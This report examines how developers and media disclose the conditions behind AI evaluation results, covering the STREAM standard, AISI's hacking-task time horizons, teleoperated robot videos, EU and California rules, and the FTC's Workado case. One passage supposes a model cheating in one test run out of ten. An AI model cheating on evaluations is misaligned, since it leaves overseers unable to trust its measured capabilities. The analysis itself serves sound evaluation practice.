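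A report that compares a model with people needs further details. STREAM calls for reports to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and whether their version of the test differed from the model's. By the same standard, OpenAI would have had to name the group of candidates it compared GPT-4 with when it reported the model's rank on the bar exam.

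Other studies compare what people can do with and without a model, as the Oxford medical study did. STREAM offers only preliminary advice on such studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft on the subject in November, with comments open until 22 February.

A benchmark's name alone may not identify what a score covers. Reuel and colleagues therefore trace each score through up to five levels, from a family of related benchmarks down to the scoring rule. In their example, GPT-5's 99.4% "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. Without that detail, a reader might compare it with another model's score on different questions.

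### Reports for different readers

Evaluation Cards have separate views for research and policy readers, because a researcher who wants to repeat a test has different questions from an official who wants to rely on it. Both views draw on which settings are missing, how much documentation exists, who reported the score, and how results from different sources compare. Evaluators do not have to fill in another form, which makes the system easier to adopt. But if nobody published a setting, the tool can only flag it as missing.

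The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that NIST's advice on qualified claims is meant for technical readers, although insurers and regulators also rely on test results. The Box Commons is a little-known group with an interest in certifying AI systems, but its point is sound, because a confidence interval does not help an insurer who doesn't know that the test left out the situation the policy covers.

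STREAM has a similar weakness as a guide to headlines. Assessors give a report one point, half a point or none for each criterion, so a report could lose only one point for omitting the condition that most changes the meaning of the result. A high total also does not mean that the test was good, because STREAM covers only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues state that a full description of a poor test can meet the standard, since readers can then see that the test was poor.

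### A sentence that carries its conditions

AISI gives a good example of a sentence that states a result with its main conditions. Using METR's time horizon method on hacking tasks, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's testing setup, a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks similar to those in its "narrow cyber suite". Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes.

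AISI's original sentence has 42 words. Readers could take a shorter version, "Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do 16 minutes of hacking", to mean that the model works for 16 minutes, that it always succeeds, or that it can break into any system. The original prevents the first misreading by referring to experts' time and the second by including the 80% success rate. It prevents the third by referring to the task suite, which consists of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses.

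A journalist who left out the token budget would err in the other direction, making the model look weaker than it is. AISI keeps the budget low to compare models over time, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. On its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many.

AISI's post gives other conditions further down. Experts completed only a little over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, so AISI used estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The shortage of long tasks hardly affects a 16-minute estimate, but it matters a great deal for Mythos Preview, which passed all six every time. A headline about that model's horizon should therefore state that the model had reached the limit of the test.

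The same approach would have improved the Washington Post's headline about OpenAI's robot hand, which claimed that the hand had "Learned to Solve a Rubik's Cube on its Own". A better headline and opening sentence would be:

> **Robot hand learns to turn a Rubik's cube, while ordinary software picks the moves**
>
> In tests on a cube with built-in sensors, the hand completed a 43-step scramble in two of ten attempts.

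The headline states what the hand learned. The sentence below it gives the success rate and mentions the sensors, because the hand never completed the scramble without them. The motion-capture system and the choice of scramble can come later in the article, and the details of the neural networks in an appendix.

A report should state a condition in its headline or opening sentence if readers would otherwise assume something different and draw a different conclusion. That usually means stating which system was tested, any important help it had, how often it succeeded, and the largest difference between the test and the use readers have in mind. For the 2024 olympiad result, the help was that people translated the problems. For AISI's simulated networks, the largest difference was that nobody was defending them.

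When a company shows only its best attempt, the report should also state the number of attempts near the claim. As with the shirt-folding robot, the best of ten attempts is much weaker evidence of reliability than success on a single attempt announced in advance. Margins of error, grading methods and exact prompts can usually go in an appendix. But when the claim is that one model beats another by a few points, the margin of error should be near the claim too, because the difference may fall within it.

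### Objections to fuller disclosure

A newspaper headline has room for about a dozen words, so AISI's sentence would not fit. The article's opening sentence can include some of the conditions, as in the Rubik's cube example, but many people will read only the headline. The headline therefore has to include the most important condition, even if it leaves out the success rate.

Length is also a concern for the full report, since companies often write it under tight deadlines. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. But they require all the information to be in one document, so a developer cannot refer readers to a benchmark's original paper for the human scores. This adds some length, but it makes it harder to omit a condition that another document reports, as OpenAI's announcement did with the cube's sensors described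 in its paper.

Companies may also want to protect their methods. STREAM lets them withhold sensitive details if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers must then trust a judgment they cannot check, as they do with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. However, the conditions most worth putting in a headline rarely reveal a trade secret. Tesla could disclose that a person was controlling Optimus without explaining how the robot's hands work.

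Some details could help people build weapons or break into computers. ISED suggests sharing different amounts with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the developer, who needs to know about a flaw to fix it. Evaluators can explain how they wrote and checked a set of dangerous questions, and add harmless invented examples, without publishing the questions. They could also report how often a prompt got past a model's safeguards without printing the prompt.

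Another problem is that developers may train later models on published test questions, deliberately or not. A high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. ISED recommends keeping a large share of the questions private, since developers can also use the published ones to generate similar training material. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 70% on equally hard private ones, the public score is probably inflated. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that NIST launched in July to test models on data that only NIST holds.

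Outsiders cannot find mistakes in private test questions. The errors researchers found in the public customer-service benchmark might have gone unnoticed for years in a private one. An evaluator could reduce this risk by letting a few outside experts inspect the questions. The danger of leaks is a reason to withhold test questions, but a report can still state how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use.

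The hardest conditions to report are those that nobody knew mattered. Clever Hans's owner could not have disclosed that the horse was reading people's faces, and KataGo's developer could not have warned users about ring-shaped groups before anyone had found the weakness. Evaluators can at least vary the conditions they suspect matter and keep records that others can search later. For a robot, the record could be uncut footage of every attempt, and for an AI agent it is a transcript of every step. The group that wrote Princeton University's comment found in transcripts from the customer-service benchmark that the agents' most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final scores had not revealed.

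## Are the conditions disclosed today, and does disclosure work?

The STREAM reporting standard appeared in August 2025. Two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked how far three company reports from that spring already met it. All three researchers had co-written STREAM, and they deliberately picked companies that were among the most open.

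| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria met at least partly | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 on any test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |
| Human scores on a virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled margin of error on that test | No | No | Yes |
| Sample question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
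| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, so each company could improve by copying the others. No report met any of the other seven, even in part, including those in the last three rows of the table.

OpenAI named the format it used for the virology test, but a reader could not have known that this format hid an improvement from o1 to its successor, o3. Each question had one right answer, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later recommended a harder version where the model has to find every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

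Adding a missing comparison can also mislead. When Reed and colleagues put human experts' scores beside Gemini's, Gemini scored higher on three of six tests and about the same on the rest. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a note under the chart. They compared three reports on one kind of risk, and had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

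Reuel and colleagues used their Evaluation Cards tool to examine about 102,000 published scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They looked for the minimum settings needed to rerun a test, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a model's score on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

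These figures probably make reporting look worse than it is. The tool draws on databases and leaderboards, so a setting a company published only in a PDF may count as missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers wanted, or three of 28 items. But the tool had matching documentation records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so part of the shortfall may come from gaps in the tool's own coverage.

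It is more worrying that only one party had reported the score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Among 181 sets of scores from several organisations, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Different settings may well explain many of those disagreements, but nobody can check this when the settings are missing.

The only recent count for robot videos is small and comes from a little-known explainer website. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from six makers on 28 October.

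| Does the video or the maker's page state that the robot acts on its own? | Videos |
|---|---|
| Yes | 3, all from Figure |
| Partly | 1, from AGIBOT |
| No | 5, from Boston Dynamics (3), Unitree and UBTECH |
| Not checked | 1, from 1X |

Three of the five unlabelled videos came from one company, so the count can't support a percentage for the industry. A missing label also doesn't mean a person was steering the robot. Unitree marks some of its posts "Fully Autonomous" but left the label off the launch of its newest robot. 1X's chief executive said on-screen text marked the autonomous scenes in its launch video, but the text of the company's post of that video, which had 69 million impressions, included no label.

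Figure also disclosed most of the conditions behind one of its results. Its robot succeeded 56% of the time in 30 homes it had never seen, compared with 9% without a new kind of training. Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The company took these measurements itself, but readers can tell what was measured.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code or in some other way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or access to a model.

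The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the models that pose the largest risks. Before releasing one, a company must send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires companies to publish a report instead. The table lists the duties of large developers, which California defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

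| | EU code: report to the regulator | EU code: published summary | California: published report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | All that bear on the largest risks | High-level description | Summary |
| Elicitation and scoring | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Comparison with people | Where applicable | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sample outputs | At least five per relevant test, chosen at random | Not specified | Not specified |
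| Outside evaluators | Their reports if available, or a reason for using none | Not specified | How far they were involved |
| Permitted redactions | Only where national security law requires them | To protect safety measures and commercial secrets | Trade secrets, security and legal duties, with an explanation |

The EU regulator therefore receives most of what a careful reader would want, but the public may not. Random samples are a good defence against hand-picked successes. However, if a model cheated in one run out of ten, five samples would include no cheating 59% of the time, though the AI Office can ask for more.

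The code also treats elicitation as part of the test's quality. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies' elicitation has to match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use.

California requires far less detail, but its law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so the ban would not cover an inflated bar exam percentile. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law treats as large. New York and Illinois have since enacted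 frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports this only as a possible breach. Outsiders can notice that a document is missing, but they would need to see the underlying tests to tell that a summary of them is misleading. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar complaint, quoting an expert report's warning about AI policy for California that "transparency alone is insufficient" without independent verification.

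### The Workado case

Ordinary consumer law covers claims that these rules leave out. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that advertise a product's performance without evidence. Its 2025 case against Workado concerned a narrow result that looked general because a condition was omitted.

Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Workado took the underlying model from the internet, where students in Norway had posted it after writing an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% accuracy figure came from tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had disclosed the academic focus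 in the model's name, "RoBERTa-academic-detector".

The students had also published results for other kinds of text, but summaries of the case usually misstate them. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%. It caught 53.2% of the AI-written non-academic text. Accuracy also depends on how often a detector correctly identifies human writing, so a fall "from 98% to 53%" compares two different measures. The FTC itself made this mistake in its April 2025 press release, calling 53% the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content.

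The complaint adds that the tool would do "barely better than a coin toss". That is too harsh if the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% accuracy on AI text came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts. The model would then have correctly identified about 96% of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8), compared with half for a coin toss. The advertised 98% accuracy was still badly wrong for the people who bought the tool, because it missed nearly half of the AI-written text.

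Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC approved the final order 3–0, barring the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The proposed version, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), contained no fine. It required the company's records to include its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected uses, which comes close to a legal duty to consider external validity.

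It is less clear whether Workado has to show the public anything. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the agency's summary of the final order does not list that duty.

The order binds only Workado, although other companies can see what the FTC objected to. The agency may also have become less willing to bring AI cases. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against another AI company, Rytr, partly because it considered the order a burden on innovation. But in that case the FTC objected to punishing a service for how people might misuse it, which is different from punishing a company for advertising a false accuracy rate.

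### Who can check the stated conditions

A regulator can demand records after a complaint. Checking a company's account of its tests before then requires access to its models and staff. Outside evaluators have often had little access to either, and little time.

Two companies widened that access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that six METR staff members had received access much like an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. The four groups publish independently,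 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

With this access, an evaluator could check conditions that readers can't see, such as how many runs a company discarded before reporting a score. How much readers benefit depends on what is redacted, which was already a problem in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. Forecasters lose little if a redaction removes a trade secret but leaves the number of attempts, the tools and the human help. But if it removes the reason for a conclusion, they have only the evaluator's reputation to go on. Evaluators could help by stating what kind of evidence is missing and whether their conclusion would hold without it.

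None of these agreements covers robot makers. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tested 1X's home robot in 2025 learned how it was controlled by being in the building, where a voice explained that someone in another room was operating it remotely.

### Do caveats survive, and do readers notice them?

Even an accurate disclosure is useful only if it reaches people and changes what they believe. The best evidence comes from health news, where Petroc Sumner's group in Cardiff followed its study of exaggerated press releases with a randomised trial. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues worked with nine press offices to randomly assign 312 releases to four groups: those with headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, those with an explicit caveat about cause and effect, those with both, and those with neither.

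| Outcome | With the change v. without, by assigned group | With the change v. without, by what the release contained |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% v. 52% | 60% v. 32% |
| News stories with a caveat about cause | 15% v. 10% | 20% v. 0% |
| Coverage of releases with matched claims | 55% v. 55% | 58% v. 60% |
| Coverage of releases with a caveat | 53% v. 56% | 66% v. 52% |

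The first column of results is the fair comparison because releases were assigned to groups at random. It shows little difference between the groups, partly because press officers in every group had started to write more cautiously on their own. The second column shows larger differences, but the releases that press officers chose to word cautiously may have differed in other ways. Neither column suggests that cautious wording greatly reduces coverage, so a company's press office can't easily claim that nobody would report an accurate headline.

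Even when the press release contained a caveat, four-fifths of the news stories left it out. Journalists kept an accurate headline much more often. This is a reason to put the condition of an AI result in the claim itself ("robot folds shirt by remote control") rather than in a warning further down.

Readers seem to notice a caveat when the story they read includes one. Experiments by Bott, Bratton and colleagues support the claim in their paper's title, *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019). Readers can miss subtler differences in wording. In *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (2017), Adams, Sumner and colleagues found that people did not consistently distinguish "might cause" from "associated with", although a scientist would. Readers may be just as unlikely to distinguish "the robot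 can fold" from "the robot folded".

### When disclosure fails or backfires

If viewers assume the worst about an unlabelled video, every maker with an autonomous robot has a reason to label it, even without a rule, and viewers can soon infer that the unlabelled robots aren't autonomous. Jin, Luca and Martin tested whether people are this suspicious of silence in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021). One player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and earned more when the other player guessed high. Players revealed high numbers and hid lower ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Viewers of robot videos rarely get such feedback, since they seldom learn later whether a person was controlling the robot.

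Labelling only some items can make the rest more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues attached warnings to some false news headlines, and people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. A rule that makes companies label teleoperation could have the same effect if it is enforced unevenly, because viewers might assume the robot in an unlabelled clip is autonomous.

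Disclosure can also change how the discloser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A company that has put "edited for length" under a video might similarly feel free to edit more.

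The parallel with test conditions is imperfect. A reader who can do the arithmetic can work out from "best of ten attempts" how far to adjust an estimate, but not from learning that an adviser has a conflict of interest.

### An experiment with forecasters and officials

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether disclosing the conditions of an AI demonstration improves the judgments of forecasters or officials. The studies of caveats used health news, and a story that sounds more cautious does not necessarily give its readers more accurate beliefs.

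The earlier shirt-folding example shows why the difference matters. Viewers who start with a 20% estimate that the robot is reliable should raise it to about 30% after seeing the clip if they don't know how the company chose it. They should raise it to 53% if they learn that the clip shows a single announced attempt, but only to 22% if they learn that it shows the best of ten. Useful disclosure therefore moves these last two estimates apart. A label that pushed everyone down to 20% would look like a success in a study of caution, but it would make forecasts based on the single attempt much worse.

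A research team could test this with 50 versions of a robot's control software, ten reliable and forty unreliable, as measured over several hundred attempts each. It would recruit 300 forecasters and 300 officials and tell them that a fifth of the versions are reliable. Everyone would watch clips of reliable and unreliable versions, estimating the probability that the version shown is reliable before and after each clip. A third of each profession would be told nothing about how the team chose the clip, a third would read the selection method in the headline, and a third would find it in an appendix, making six groups of 100. If answers to a clip have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the team would have about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups.

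The team would know the right answer for every clip, so it could measure over-updating and under-updating directly. It could also ask each participant to write a two-sentence briefing, then have a colleague make a forecast from the briefing alone, to test whether the condition is lost in retelling. The team could also ask officials to decide whether to spend part of a budget on a precaution, because a disclosure might change their estimates without changing what they do.

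The task would be easier than real forecasting, because real forecasters do not know what share of robots are reliable. The experiment would also not measure any change in how companies behave once they have to disclose. A second version could include that by having some participants play the company. They would choose the clips and write the labels, and would earn a bonus for every viewer who believes the robot is reliable.
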